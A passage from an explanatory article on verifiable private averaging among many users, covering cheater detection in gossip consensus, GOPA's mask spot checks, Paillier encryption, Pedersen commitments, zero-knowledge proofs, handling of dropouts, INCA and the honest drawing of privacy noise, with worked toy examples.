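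If the equation fails, D may have cheated, or one of D's neighbours may have sent the checker a false running total. The checker waits one step to find out which. If a neighbour lied, an honest D would notice that the neighbour had sent out two different totals, and would stop trusting it. If D doesn't drop anyone, the checker drops D.

A cheater can also declare an honest neighbour untrustworthy. The neighbour knows this is false and drops the accuser. The network loses one link, which may slow the averaging but doesn't change the result.

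The method can fail if two cheaters are neighbours. Hadjicostis and Domínguez-García give the example of six nodes in a line, where the last two collude. The fifth node can claim that any change in its value came from the sixth, and no honest node can check this, because the sixth node's only neighbour is the fifth.

### Attackers who misbehave only some of the time

When trust scores come from noisy outside evidence, a cheater can hide by attacking only some of the time. *Multi-Agent Trustworthy Consensus under Random Dynamic Attacks* uses scores between 0 and 1 that a receiver derives from physical evidence, such as the direction of a radio signal. Suppose honest transmissions score 0.8 on average and attacks score 0.4. A cheater that attacks half the time averages 0.6, so a rule that drops neighbours with an average below 0.5 won't catch it.

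Under the proposed rule, a node adds up each neighbour's scores and drops any neighbour whose total is too far below the highest total among the neighbours. The permitted gap grows, for instance as t^0.7 after t steps. Gaps between honest neighbours arise by chance and typically grow only as √t. The cheater's expected gap grows by 0.2 per step, so it eventually exceeds the limit.

By the paper's formulas, the permitted gap after 1,000 steps is about 126 and the cheater's expected gap is 200. At that point, the probability that an honest node still trusts the cheater is at most 6.4 per cent. For a node with ten neighbours, the probability of wrongly dropping a particular honest one is at most 0.4 per cent. After 5,000 steps, both probabilities are below one in 100,000.

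A cheater can stay below the limit by attacking less often. After 5,000 steps the permitted gap is about 388, and at 0.4 per attack, the expected gap reaches that size after about 970 attacks. The method also doesn't remove a cheater's earlier influence. Nodes can reduce it by waiting for the scores to become more reliable before they start averaging, and the paper bounds the remaining error for any chosen probability of failure. One advantage of the method is that nodes don't have to reveal what they received from others.

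*Resilient Tracking with Strongly Malicious Agents* (Paritosh and Kaplan, 2026) studies sensors that track a changing signal together. The cheaters ignore their neighbours and broadcast biased measurements. Each honest sensor takes the difference between a neighbour's value and its own latest measurement, squares it and divides by twice the variance of its own noise. It keeps a running average of the results and ignores the neighbour while this average is above a threshold.

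Paritosh and Kaplan simulated 50 sensors. The 25 cheaters among them added a bias between 2.5 and 5 to their measurements, whose noise had a variance of at most 1. The running averages separated the cheaters from the honest neighbours. The tracking error was about as small as that of an existing method with all links to cheaters removed.

A small bias can still go undetected. By the formulas, with a noise variance of 1 and a threshold of 2, this includes a constant bias of up to about 1.4. Short bursts can also go undetected. A bias of 20 in a single step adds about 200 to that step's result, but after 1,000 ordinary steps it raises the running average by only 0.2. Paritosh and Kaplan suggest averaging over a window of recent steps instead.

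This test works because all the sensors measure the same signal. When people average their incomes, a very different number from a neighbour is not evidence of cheating.

### The cost in privacy

To check a neighbour's arithmetic, a node must see the numbers that went into it. In plain gossip, A learns only the values that its own neighbours send. With two-hop checks, A also learns that C started at 0.90, even though they have no link. Trust scores based on radio signals avoid this extra exposure, but nodes still send their own values openly.

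If nodes hide their values with fresh noise at each step, recomputation becomes unreliable. A can't tell whether D's 0.20 is a lie or 0.40 with noise added. If A tolerates small errors to allow for noise, a cheater can tell lies of the same size without being caught.

*Security Protection in Cooperative Control of Multi-agent Systems* (2021) tries to protect starting values against participants who are both malicious and curious. Each honest node runs an attack detector whose threshold shrinks exponentially over time. This suits noise that also fades, and it can limit the total damage. If the threshold started at 0.1 and fell by 10 per cent at each step, a cheater who always stayed just below it could add at most 0.1/(1 − 0.9) = 1 to the total. Among 100 nodes, that would shift the average by 0.01.

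In *Average consensus with resilience and privacy guarantees without losing accuracy* (2025), each node adds noise to the first value it shares and removes it one step later, so the average stays exact. The honest nodes reach their correct average as long as the number of cheaters stays within the scheme's assumed limit. The paper gives an exact algebraic condition under which a node's privacy fails.

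The noise hides little from a neighbour who can see everything a node receives. Suppose D adds 2.00 to its 0.30 and sends 2.30, while A and C send 0.10 and 0.90. The ordinary rule would move D to 1.15 + 0.25 = 1.40, but D subtracts the 2.00 and announces −0.60. A would need all three messages to check D's arithmetic, and they would also let it work out that D subtracted 2.00 and therefore started at 0.30.

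Because the average stays exact, the scheme also can't offer differential privacy.

GOPA avoids part of this conflict, because neighbours could check each other's gossip on the published numbers without seeing the private ones. But if they caught a user cheating and removed its number, its partners would have to reveal the masks they shared with it, as they do when someone drops out. The neighbours also couldn't tell whether a user had computed its published number correctly. If the user had added a mask that doesn't cancel, the error would be in its number before the gossip started, so every later calculation would pass the check.

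## Opening a random sample of the masks

To find a mask that doesn't cancel, users have to check each other's published numbers without seeing the private values inside them. Dellenbach and colleagues propose such a check for the 2018 version of GOPA, which uses only cancelling masks to hide values. Each user posts an encrypted record of its sums and then publicly reveals a random sample of its masks.

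### Adding up encrypted numbers

The users encrypt with the Paillier scheme, a public-key system from 1999. Anyone can encrypt a number with a user's public key, but only that user can decrypt it. The scheme is additively homomorphic, which means multiplying the encryptions of two numbers gives an encryption of their sum.

To set up a key, a user picks two large primes p and q and publishes N = pq and a suitable number g. To encrypt a whole number m, the user draws a random number r and computes

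ε(m) = g^m · r^N mod N².

Multiplying two such numbers adds the exponents of g and multiplies the random numbers. With a toy key of p = 5, q = 7 and g = 36, encrypting 3 with r = 2 gives 683, and encrypting 4 with r = 3 gives 1062. Their product modulo 35² is 146, which is the encryption of 7 with r = 6. Real keys use primes hundreds of digits long. Users scale their values to whole numbers before encrypting them.

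Each user posts its public key and its encrypted private value before the masking starts. Each time it agrees on a mask with a partner, it posts the encrypted mask. At the end, it posts the encrypted sum of its masks and its encrypted masked value. A user with 40 partners therefore posts 43 encrypted numbers. Nobody may change a post afterwards, and Dellenbach and colleagues suggest enforcing this with a blockchain.

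Anyone can now multiply a user's encrypted masks and compare the product with the encrypted sum that the user posted. A second multiplication checks that the private value and the masks add up to the masked value. The user must encrypt each sum with the product of the earlier random numbers, like the 6 in the toy example, because a correct sum encrypted with any other random number would fail the comparison.

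### Why users have to open some masks

These checks cover only one user at a time. In the earlier table's example with three users A, B and C, without the independent noise, A and B have agreed that A adds 3.10 and B subtracts it. But A adds 3.40, posts an encryption of 3.40 and publishes 4.40 instead of 4.10. All of A's and B's sums are correct, but the 0.30 that B doesn't cancel raises the average from 0.50 to 0.60.

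Each user has its own key with its own N, so multiplying A's and B's encrypted halves doesn't show whether they cancel. If A and B used the same key, anyone could multiply the halves and check whether the result encrypts zero, but someone would have to hold the key's secret part, and that person could decrypt everyone's private value. The 2022 version of GOPA solves this with commitments, which need no secret key and let anyone compare the two halves without opening them.

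In the 2018 version, a public draw selects a fraction 1 − β of each user's masks after everyone has posted their encrypted masks. The user reveals each selected mask and the random number used to encrypt it, so anyone can repeat the encryption and compare the result with the user's post. The partner reveals only its own random number, which lets anyone encrypt the opposite value under the partner's key and compare that with the partner's post. If the draw selects the mask that A shares with B, A has to reveal 3.40, because no other number matches A's post. The encryption of −3.40 under B's key then does not match B's post.

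The draw must be unpredictable, or cheaters would falsify only the masks that will stay closed. Sabater and colleagues describe a method in which all users commit to random numbers, then reveal them and add them up. A single honest user is enough to make the total random.

### The chance of catching a cheater

Every mask is on two lists, one for each partner. The draw misses it on the first list with probability β and on the second with probability β, so it stays hidden with probability β². If C masks in the whole group don't cancel, all of them stay hidden with probability at most β^(2C). The others therefore catch at least one with probability

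P ≥ 1 − β^(2C).

| Share of each user's masks that the draw selects | One uncancelled mask | Five | Ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 per cent (β = 0.5) | 75% | 99.9% | 99.9999% |
| 30 per cent (β = 0.7) | 51% | 97% | 99.9% |
| 10 per cent (β = 0.9) | 19% | 65% | 88% |

The true chance of detection is somewhat higher if one user holds several of the uncancelled masks, because the draw takes a fixed number from each list. A user with 40 masks has to open exactly 20 of them at β = 0.5, so someone who falsifies 21 is certain to be caught.

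### What the opened masks cost in privacy

An opened mask no longer protects either partner, because anyone can subtract it from their published numbers. On average, the draw opens a share 1 − β² of all masks, which is also the chance of catching a single uncancelled mask. To catch such a mask 99 per cent of the time, a group therefore has to open an average of 99 per cent of its masks.

If a user has 40 partners and β = 0.5, the user opens 20 masks and its partners open about 10 more, so about 10 stay hidden. At β = 0.9, about 32 stay hidden.

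Colluders weaken the protection further because they know every mask they share with an honest user. If half of all users collude and β = 0.5, only about 5 of an honest user's 40 masks remain unknown to them. By chance, about one honest user in 300 has none left. The colluders can work out that user's value exactly, since this version of GOPA adds no independent noise.

Dellenbach and colleagues measure privacy by how uncertain the colluders remain about a user's value after seeing all the messages they can. If values and masks both follow bell curves, and the masks have ten times the variance of the values, then by their formula 20 hidden masks shared with honest partners preserve at least 95 per cent of the original variance, and five preserve at least 82 per cent.

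The proposed remedy is to give each user more partners from the start. Keeping the same number of masks hidden takes 1/β² times as many partners, so 40 partners become 160 at β = 0.5 and about 50 at β = 0.9. With 160 partners, the chance that an honest user has no protective mask left falls from one in 300 to about one in ten billion, but every user has to agree on and encrypt four times as many masks. The group must also fix β in advance so users know how many partners they need.

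### How much one uncancelled mask can do

At β = 0.9, a cheater with one false mask escapes detection four times out of five. Dellenbach and colleagues accept that small-scale cheating often goes undetected, but argue that it can't affect the result much because the numbers are bounded with high probability and there are many users.

The bound holds for honest masks, which come from an agreed distribution. The procedure doesn't force a cheater to use that distribution, and an encrypted 4,000 looks the same as an encrypted 3. A cheater can shift the average of 10,000 users by 0.05 by adding an extra 500 to one mask that the partner doesn't subtract. This counts as only one uncancelled mask, so it escapes detection with probability 25 per cent at β = 0.5 and 81 per cent at β = 0.9. Splitting the 500 over five masks would reduce the probability to at most 0.1 per cent at β = 0.5, so a cheater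 does best to put everything into a single mask.

The group could also look for extreme published numbers. With the mask sizes from the earlier examples, an extra 4,000 would stand out, but an extra 500 wouldn't. Forty colluders could still hide 4,000 by spreading it among themselves. One of them adds 4,000 that nobody subtracts, then passes 100 to each of the other 39 through masks that cancel. Each of the forty publishes a number that is only 100 too high, but the average rises by 0.4. There is still only one uncancelled mask that the random sample could catch.

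The argument does work if every mask must lie between public limits −B and B. An uncancelled pair then leaves at most 2B in the total, and C such pairs shift the average by at most 2BC/n. If B is five standard deviations, or about 174, a shift of 0.1 among 10,000 users takes at least three uncancelled pairs. The probability that all three go undetected is at most 1.6 per cent at β = 0.5, but up to 53 per cent at β = 0.9. Among a million users, the same shift would take almost 300 uncancelled pairs, and there is practically no chance that all of them would go undetected.

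Enforcing such limits requires a range proof for each mask. Dellenbach and colleagues mention range proofs only for the private values, which also need them because the draw never opens a private value. Without one, a cheater could enter 5,000 as its input and pass every other check.

### Who takes the blame

When two halves don't match, the procedure puts both partners on a public list of cheaters. In the example, everyone sees that A opened 3.40 and that B's half isn't −3.40. Only A and B know whether they had agreed on 3.10 or 3.40, so B is listed even though it did nothing wrong. A malicious user who doesn't mind being on the list can put honest partners there too.

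The same problem arose decades earlier in *The Dining Cryptographers Problem* (Chaum, 1988), which describes a protocol for sending anonymous messages. Each pair of participants shares a secret random bit, and everyone announces the sum of their bits modulo 2. The shared bits cancel in the total, so a participant can send a 1 anonymously by flipping their announcement. If someone disrupts the messages, the participants can open the bits for that round, but a disrupter may then lie about a bit to cast suspicion on a partner. Chaum points out that framing many people this way is hard, because the disrupter is a party to every disputed bit. Each falsely accused partner also knows who lied and can refuse to share bits with that person again.

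Waidner and Pfitzmann (1989), in *The Dining Cryptographers in the Disco*, describe how a group can remove a key shared by two participants who keep disagreeing about it, without expelling either of them. After enough disputes, the attackers share keys only with each other. Waidner and Pfitzmann also warn that expelling an honest participant leaves the others less anonymous, and that a technical fault can look like an attack. They recommend giving an accused participant at least a second chance.

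A group computing an average could do something similar. If A and B both open their halves, the others can subtract the leftover 0.30, and the average returns to 0.50 regardless of which one lied.

The partners need signatures to find out who lied. In the 2022 version of GOPA, both partners sign the agreed mask before they post anything. If A then opens 3.40, B can show A's signature on 3.10. Chaum had proposed signing the shared bits for the same reason, but he noted that a signature also lets a partner prove the secret to outsiders later. He therefore proposed splitting the shared bit into two parts that add up to it, with each partner signing only one.

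A cheater whose false mask is drawn can also go offline and blame its connection, but the detection formula assumes that everyone posts what the procedure requires. Asharov and Orlandi's *Calling out Cheaters* prevents this escape in two-party computations by having the tested party submit its answers to all possible checks without learning which one the other party has chosen. In a public draw the choice isn't secret, so the group would have to treat a failure to respond as cheating, and would sometimes punish an honest user with a bad connection. Sabater and colleagues suggest penalties for users who repeatedly drop out at the most inconvenient times.

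Whether the risk of detection deters anyone depends on what the cheater stands to gain and lose. Asharov and Orlandi assign a value U_h to honest participation, U_c to successful cheating and U_f to getting caught. Cheating doesn't pay if the probability of detection is greater than

(U_c − U_h)/(U_c − U_f).

If these values are 0, 10 and −30, the probability of detection must exceed 25 per cent. For a single uncancelled mask, this means the draw must select just over 13 per cent of each user's masks. Signed evidence that convinces outsiders makes getting caught worse for the cheater. If it lowers U_f to −90, the required probability falls to 10 per cent, and the draw needs to select only just over 5 per cent of the masks. Better evidence therefore lets the group keep more masks hidden. But this calculation assumes that the gain from cheating is fixed. If mask size is unlimited, a cheater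 can increase the gain by choosing a larger mask, without raising the risk of detection.

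## Proving each step with commitments and zero-knowledge proofs

Opening a random sample of masks weakens honest users' protection, and the sample can still miss a cheater who puts their whole bias into one mask. The 2022 version of GOPA avoids both problems by having users prove that every mask cancels without opening any of them. Users prove the rest of their arithmetic in a similar way. Sabater and colleagues (2022) want each user to prove all four conditions for a correct average. Two are about sums: the published value follows the formula, and the two halves of each mask are exact opposites. The third is that the private value is a valid input, which mainly takes a range proof, and agrees with any data the user has committed to before. The fourth is that the independent noise comes from the agreed bell curve. This takes much more work to prove, and the next section explains how users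 do it.

### Commitments that add up

A commitment is a published code that fixes a hidden number, so that its owner can't change it later. GOPA uses a scheme that Torben Pedersen published in 1991. All users share two public numbers, g and h, and a rule for multiplying in which exponents wrap around at a large prime q. To commit to a value x, a user draws a random number r and posts

Com(x, r) = g^x · h^r.

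Multiplying two commitments adds their exponents, so the product is a commitment to the sum:

Com(x, r) · Com(y, s) = g^(x+y) · h^(r+s) = Com(x + y, r + s).

As a small example, take g = 2 and h = 3 and keep only the remainder after dividing by 23. Both 2^11 and 3^11 leave a remainder of 1, so exponents wrap around at 11, and −4 is the same exponent as 7. Suppose A and B agree on a mask of 4, which A adds and B subtracts. They also agree on a random number, 7, and A uses 7 while B uses −7.

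| | Value | Random number | Commitment |
|---|---|---|---|
| A's half | 4 | 7 | 9 |
| B's half | −4 | −7 | 18 |
| B's half if B cheats | −3 | −7 | 13 |

If both are honest, the product is 9 × 18 = 162, which leaves a remainder of 1. This is the commitment to zero with randomness zero, so the masks cancel. If B commits to −3 instead, the product is 9 × 13 = 117, which leaves 2 instead of 1, and everyone can see that the masks don't cancel. Unlike the Paillier scheme, Pedersen's has no secret key, so everyone can use the same g and h.

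The posted 9 reveals nothing about the mask, because each of the eleven possible mask values produces 9 with exactly one random number. For example, 2^4 · 3^7, 2^3 · 3^3 and 2^0 · 3^2 all give 9.

This also means that A could later pretend to have committed to 3 if it found the matching random number. In the toy version, finding it takes a few seconds of trial and error. In general, A would need to know which power of g equals h (here the eighth, since 2^8 = 256 leaves a remainder of 3). Finding this exponent is the discrete logarithm problem, which no ordinary computer can solve in practice when the group is well chosen and q has about 77 digits. Someone who picked h as a secret power of g would already know the exponent, so the users derive g and h from a public random number that they draw together.

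Users scale decimal values to whole numbers. With six decimal places, for example, 0.20 becomes 200,000. They use the upper half of the exponents to represent negative numbers.

### Proofs about hidden numbers

Multiplying commitments is enough to compare two halves of a mask. For other statements, users need zero-knowledge proofs, which show that a statement about hidden numbers is true and reveal nothing else about them. The basic one shows that a user knows the value x and the random number r behind a commitment C:

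1. The user draws two new random numbers a and b and posts K = g^a · h^b.
2. A checker picks a random challenge c.
3. The user answers with d = a + c·x and e = b + c·r.
4. The checker accepts if g^d · h^e = K · C^c.

For example, A's commitment is 9, with x = 4 and r = 7. If A draws a = 1 and b = 5, it posts K = 3. For the challenge c = 3, the answers are d = 13 and e = 26, which wrap around to 2 and 4. The checker computes 2^2 · 3^4 and 3 · 9^3, and both leave a remainder of 2, so A passes.

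The answer d doesn't reveal x, because the checker doesn't know a. But a user who can answer two different challenges for the same K must know x. For c = 5, A's answer would be d = 10, and the two answers give x = (10 − 2)/(5 − 3) = 4. Someone who doesn't know what is in the commitment can therefore prepare for at most one challenge. The chance of guessing that challenge is 1 in 11 in the toy version and practically zero with the much larger numbers used in practice.

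Users can't rely on a checker to pick the challenge honestly, and the checkers may not be online at the same time. Each user therefore computes the challenge from its own posts with a cryptographic hash function, whose output nobody can predict, and anyone can repeat the computation later. The user must include both K and the commitment in the hash. Otherwise, it could compute the challenge first and then construct a commitment to fit it.

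**Sums.** Suppose a user's private value is 3, its only mask is 4 and its noise is −1, so it publishes their sum, 6. With the random numbers 2, 7 and 5, its three commitments are 3, 9 and 18, and their product leaves a remainder of 3. Anyone can divide this by 2^6, the part that should come from the published value, to get 4, which equals 3^3. The user knows the exponent 3 because it chose the random numbers that add up to it (2 + 7 + 5 = 14, which wraps around to 3). It proves that it knows this exponent with a version of the basic proof that has only one exponent.

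If the user publishes 7 instead of 6, the division gives 2. The user would then have to know which power of 3 leaves a remainder of 2, and with numbers as large as those used in practice, finding that power is again a discrete logarithm problem.

**Ranges.** To prove that a hidden number lies between 0 and 7, a user writes it in binary and commits to each of the three bits. For example, 5 is 1 + 0·2 + 1·4. With the random numbers 2, 5 and 1, the commitments to the bits are 18, 13 and 6. The checker raises each commitment to the weight of its bit and multiplies the results: 18 · 13^2 · 6^4 leaves 2. Committing to 5 with the random number 2 + 2·5 + 4·1 = 16, which wraps around to 5, also gives 2. The weighted bits therefore add up to the hidden number.

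The user also has to show that each bit really is 0 or 1, without showing which. For a commitment C = g^b · h^r, it proves that it knows an s for which

C = C^b · h^s,

and it uses the same answer d for b in both equations, so that it can't switch to another b. The right-hand side is a commitment to b², so b must equal b², and only 0 and 1 do. In the example, 18 = 18^1 · 3^0 for the first bit, and 13 = 13^0 · 3^5 for the second.

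A number outside the range has no such representation. In the toy version, −1 is represented by the exponent 10, but three bits can only represent numbers up to 7. For a private value between 0 and 1 with six decimals, the whole number x must lie between 0 and 1,000,000. Twenty bits can represent numbers up to 1,048,575, which is slightly too high, so the user proves that both x and 1,000,000 − x fit into twenty bits.

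### What users post, and in what order

All commitments and proofs go on a public bulletin board, a shared record that anyone can read and no one can alter. Users sign their posts so that they can't deny them later. A blockchain could serve as the board, but Sabater and colleagues prefer something lighter that is built for this purpose. GOPA puts the work in the following order:

1. Users commit to their private data, or point to a commitment they made earlier.
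2. They draw the public random number that gives them g and h. Each user also obtains a private random seed for its noise.
3. Partners agree on their masks, and each gives the other a signed message with the agreed numbers. Only then do they post commitments to the two halves. Users also post the commitments and proofs for their inputs, noise and published values. Anyone can check them, and a user who fails a check goes on a list of cheaters.
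4. The group leaves out cheaters and users who have dropped out, and removes what remains of their masks.

If everyone must commit before anyone publishes a value, a cheater can no longer wait to see the other values and then calculate the one that produces the average it wants. Its commitments already determine the only value it can publish, so it can only publish that value or quit.

Committing to data early also limits how users can lie. In the blood-pressure regression, three of the five averages involve age. Each user commits once to its pressure, age and weight, then uses a proof like the one for bits to show that every product it contributes is the product of the committed numbers. A user who overstates its age in one average must overstate it by the same amount in the other two. If the group fits many models over several years, it can require users to keep using the values they first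 committed to, although a false value used consistently will still pass.

### The work for each user

Sabater and colleagues measure the work in exponentiations, which take up most of the computing time. A proof listed at 100 takes at most 100 exponentiations to make and another 100 to check, and the user posts at most 100 numbers from the group. In their formulas, 1/ψ is the whole number that represents the value 1, and 1/B is the number of equally likely steps that approximate the bell curve of the noise. The right-hand column assumes 40 partners, one million for both 1/ψ and 1/B, and a 256-bit q.

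| Part of the proof | Cost | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Masks and published sum | 5 per partner, plus 4 | 204 |
| Private random seed | 20 log₂(1/B) + 20 log₂(1/ψ) | 797 |
| Range of the input | 10 log₂(1/ψ) | 199 |
| Distribution of the noise | ln(1/B) · (34.1 ln(1/ψ) + 7.22 ln q) | 24,209 |
| Total | | about 25,400 |

The noise accounts for about 95 per cent of the work. Increasing a user's partners from 40 to 80 adds less than 1 per cent to the total. The group needs extra partners here only as a reserve against colluders and dropouts, whereas in the 2018 version they had to make up for the masks that the random draw opened.

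On a computer that does 10,000 exponentiations per second, a user needs about two and a half seconds to make their proofs. At 32 bytes per number, the user posts about 0.8 megabytes. Checking the proofs of all 10,000 users takes one such computer about seven hours. A model update with a million numbers would multiply these times and the amount of data, so systems that average such updates through a server use other proofs.

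To save time, the group can check only some users, drawn at random after everyone has posted their commitments. Unlike the earlier spot check, this one doesn't open any commitments, so checking more users takes more computing time but doesn't reduce privacy. A small sample can still miss a single cheater, who can then add any amount.

The users can also share the work. If each of the 10,000 users checks ten others at random, which takes about 25 seconds, a cheater has about a 1 in 22,000 chance of escaping all the checks. Even if half the users collude and never report each other, the chance is only about 1 in 150. One honest report is enough, because anyone can confirm it by repeating the check that failed. Repeating the check also exposes false accusations, so the group doesn't need the majority votes that settle disputes in open gossip.

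Colluders can try to overload one honest user by flooding it with requests to share masks. If 5,000 colluders do this, the user's proofs take about twice as much work, and it has to exchange messages with all 5,000. Its privacy doesn't suffer, because it still shares masks with the partners it picked itself.

Such an attack is easy to notice. If everyone picks 20 partners at random, a user can expect about 20 requests, with a standard deviation of about 4.5, so 60 would be a clear sign of an attack. To prevent flooding altogether, Sabater and colleagues don't let users choose their partners. Each user adds its identity number to the public random number, applies a hash function to the sum and derives a sequence of partners from the result. Anyone can repeat this calculation and reject a request from a user who isn't on the victim's list. A user may skip partners who are offline, but it should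 find enough online partners near the start of its sequence unless a large part of the network has failed.

### Privacy without assumptions, correctness with one

GOPA's security theorem guarantees that a user who passes all the checks has computed their published value correctly, as long as discrete logarithms are hard to compute. It also guarantees that the checks reveal nothing more about the user's private value, even if discrete logarithms are easy to compute.

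The difference comes from the commitments. Every possible value fits the posted 9 equally well, so no amount of computing power can recover the one A chose. But A could switch to another value by finding a random number that makes it fit, and only the difficulty of finding one prevents this. No commitment scheme can both hide the value and prevent switching when computing power is unlimited. If a code fits only one value, someone with unlimited computing power can find that value by trying them all. Each Paillier encryption in the 2018 version fits only one value, so a user can't switch to another even with unlimited computing power, but anyone who factors the user's public key can read every number the user encrypted with it.

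Pedersen commitments seem the better choice for a public record. The posts may stay online for decades, and by then someone may have a quantum computer large enough to compute discrete logarithms. That person could forge proofs in new computations, but could not learn anything from the old commitments or cheat in a computation that had already finished.

However, the guarantee covers only what the checks add. Partners agree on their masks in private messages, and GOPA relies on the encryption of those messages. An eavesdropper who stored them and broke the encryption years later could subtract the masks from a user's published value, leaving only the weak independent noise to hide the private value.

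### Expelling a cheater

A failed proof about a sum, a range or the noise concerns only the user who posted it, so that user is clearly to blame. If a mask doesn't cancel, the partners' signed messages show which partner is to blame. In the toy example, B's signature on −4 and −7 proves that B should have posted 18, not 13. A has to reveal the mask to prove this, but it would have to do so anyway once B is gone. If B refuses to sign, A can choose another partner before posting anything.

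The group then treats the expelled user like someone who has dropped out. Suppose C is expelled in the earlier three-user example, where A had published 4.15 and B −3.62. Without C's number, the published numbers average 0.265, although A's and B's private values average 0.55. A reveals that it had added 0.80 for the mask it shared with C, and B reveals that it had added −1.40 for its own mask with C.

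| | A | B | Sum | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published value | 4.15 | −3.62 | 0.53 | 0.265 |
| Remove the mask shared with C | −0.80 | +1.40 | | |
| Corrected value | 3.35 | −2.22 | 1.13 | 0.565 |

The remaining difference of 0.015 comes from the independent noise. A and B can't lie about the masks they reveal, because they also have to reveal the random numbers, so anyone can recompute the commitments and compare them with those on the board.

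In a large group, revealing these masks doesn't weaken the guarantee for honest users, because C already knew them and the privacy proof relies only on masks between honest users who stay to the end.

Expulsion deters cheaters only if they can't return under another name. Sabater and colleagues suggest tying each account to a unique person or bank account, so that cheaters would lose more by being expelled than they could gain from an attack.

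### When partners can't repair everything

If a partner disappears before a user has published its value, the user can simply leave out the mask they shared and, if necessary, agree on a new one with someone else. If the user has already published, it has to reveal the shared mask instead, and it can do so only as long as enough of its other masks stay hidden.

A user's refusal to reveal masks does not prove cheating, because so many of its partners may have gone that revealing their masks would endanger its privacy. The partners are a random sample of the whole group, so many other users are probably offline too. After a network failure, the best response may be to wait. Otherwise, the user can discard its masks and start again with new partners, or leave the masks in the total and accept a less accurate average.

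Sabater and colleagues also consider colluders who drop out on purpose. They argue that to stay undetected, such users would have to behave statistically like honest users with bad connections, and so would do no more harm than those users. This argument is convincing for the number of dropouts, but colluders can still choose when to drop out, and nobody can see the pattern while the masks stay hidden. The main protection is the repair, which removes the masks regardless of which way they would shift the result.

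Two colluders who agree on an enormous mask are a greater danger, because one can quit while the other refuses to reveal it. Sabater and colleagues want proof, for example a range proof, that any masks nobody removes aren't too large. With six decimals and limits of −174 and 174, which is five standard deviations in the earlier example, each range proof adds 290 to the workload. Each pair needs only one proof because its two masks are exact opposites. With 40 partners per user, the proofs add an average of 5,800 per user, or about 23 per cent on top of the other proofs. The mask of 10,000 from the earlier example would then fail the check before anyone could use it.

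A few leftover masks do little harm if their size is limited. In the simulation where GOPA still beat local noise after a few hundred unrepaired dropouts, the masks and noise were large enough to protect everyone even if only half the users were honest and stayed. Sabater and colleagues chose the dropouts at random and repeated the test 100 times for each number of dropouts. A rough calculation with the mask sizes from the earlier examples agrees with this result, giving a typical error of about 0.4 for 300 unrepaired dropouts, compared with 0.6 for local noise. Full repair is still worthwhile because it would reduce the error to about 0.006.

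The group can prepare for dropouts by using smaller masks and more independent noise, and a parameter κ sets the balance. The simulation used κ = 0.3. According to the paper's formulas, this makes the masks about a third as large as κ = 10 would, but it doubles the independent noise, which stays in the average even if nobody drops out.

### Dropping out with half a contribution

INCA, which Sabater and colleagues (2025) designed to handle dropouts, reduces the damage in another way, by having each user contribute its value in portions. With 20 rounds, a user contributes one twenty-first of its value (plus independent noise) at the start and another twenty-first in each round. It hides each portion with fresh noise, which it removes in the next round. Between these steps, the users mix their numbers as in gossip averaging.

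Suppose a user with the value 0.63 leaves after round 10. They have contributed eleven portions of 0.03, and only the latest piece of their temporary noise remains in the total. In GOPA, by contrast, a user who leaves may have 40 masks to clean up. The temporary noise can also be smaller than GOPA's masks, because it only has to hide a small portion at a time.

A user who leaves also takes any parts of other users' values it was holding. Every message therefore carries a weight that shows how much of the private values it contains, and at the end the group divides by the total remaining weight rather than the number of users. A user whose connection fails for a few rounds can come back and continue, whereas GOPA users can return only until the repair begins.

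The earlier comparison of INCA with GOPA involved 200 users, a tenth of whom colluded to learn the others' values. Each INCA user sent one message in each of 20 rounds, and each GOPA user exchanged masks with 20 partners. INCA had the smaller error in every setting. The comparison also included CorDP-DME, in which all users share masks with each other and nobody removes the leftover masks. It had the largest error, even though its users sent far more messages.

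INCA assumes that all participants, including colluders, are honest-but-curious, meaning that they follow the protocol. An eavesdropper may know who wrote to whom in every round and read some of the messages. The dropouts in the tests are also accidental. A cheater who contributes 0.53 instead of its 0.03 portion in one round adds 0.50 to the total, and INCA has no commitments or proofs to expose this. Pedersen commitments could in principle handle each step, because it is a weighted sum, but every user would have to post commitments in all 20 rounds.

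## Proving that the privacy noise was drawn honestly

The most demanding proof in GOPA concerns the independent noise. This noise stays in the average, so a user who chooses its value can push the result up or down. The others can't ask to see it, because anyone who knows a user's noise can subtract it. Seeing it wouldn't help much anyway, because a cheater could choose an ordinary value, such as 0.8 when honest noise has a standard deviation of 0.61. No test of that number alone can show whether it was drawn or chosen, so the proof has to cover how the user produced it.

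### A secret number plus a public one

Sabater and colleagues (2022) have each user combine a secret number with a public random one:

1. The user picks a secret whole number z between 0 and M − 1 and posts a commitment to it.
2. The group draws a public random number t.
3. The user computes the seed y = z + t modulo M, posts a commitment to y and proves that the sum is correct.

Suppose M is 10, the user commits to z = 7 and the group then draws t = 6. The sum is 13, which wraps around to y = 3. The others know t but not z, so for them y could be any of the ten digits. The user knows z but committed to it before the group drew t. Since every t was equally likely, every y was too.

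To prove the sum, the user shows that y = z + t − b·M for a hidden b that is either 0 or 1, and adds range proofs for z and y. If M is a million, this takes about 400 exponentiations.

The proof doesn't show that z was random, but z doesn't need to be random for the average to be accurate. A user who always commits to 0 gets y = t, which is still a fair draw. But anyone who guesses that z is 0 then knows the noise, so a user who chooses a predictable z loses their own privacy.

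### Why the public number has to come later

For other zero-knowledge proofs, users compute the random challenge themselves by hashing their own posts. If they computed t this way, a cheater could privately try many values of z and post only the one that produces the best noise. With 1,000 tries, which take a fraction of a second, the best noise is typically about 3.2 standard deviations above zero. If 1,000 of 10,000 users did this, they would raise the average by about 0.20. Retrying doesn't help with the other proofs, because practically no challenge lets a false statement pass. Here every t leads to a valid proof, so a cheater can retry until it gets a favourable one. The user therefore has to post its commitment first and then wait for a number that it can't compute in advance.

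Each user also needs its own t. If everyone shared one t, 1,000 colluders could commit to the same z and receive the same noise. They couldn't choose its direction, but they would typically shift the average by 0.061 instead of 0.0019. *VDDP* (Sun and He, 2025) describes a similar attack on privacy, in which two colluding servers that publish noisy statistics might add r and −r. Each number looks like a correct draw, but the two cancel and leave the data less protected. Sun and He prove that if the public numbers are independent, the noises are too, however the servers coordinate their secret numbers. A group could get a separate public number for each user from a single draw by hashing the result with that user's identity.

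### Drawing the public number together

Users usually draw t by commit-then-reveal, which they can also use to choose which masks to open in a spot check. Each user commits to a random number, then opens it, and t is the sum of these numbers modulo M. This makes t random as long as at least one user is honest. For example, if A opens 4, B opens 9 and C opens 5, the sum is 18, so t is 8 when M is 10.

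The weakness is that C can wait until A and B have opened their numbers before deciding whether to open its own. It then knows that t will be 8 if it opens. If the group's rule is to leave out any number that stays closed, C can instead make t equal to 3 by staying silent. C knows its own z, so it can work out its noise in both cases and choose. If it picks the larger of these two fair draws, its noise will be on average 0.56 standard deviations above zero.

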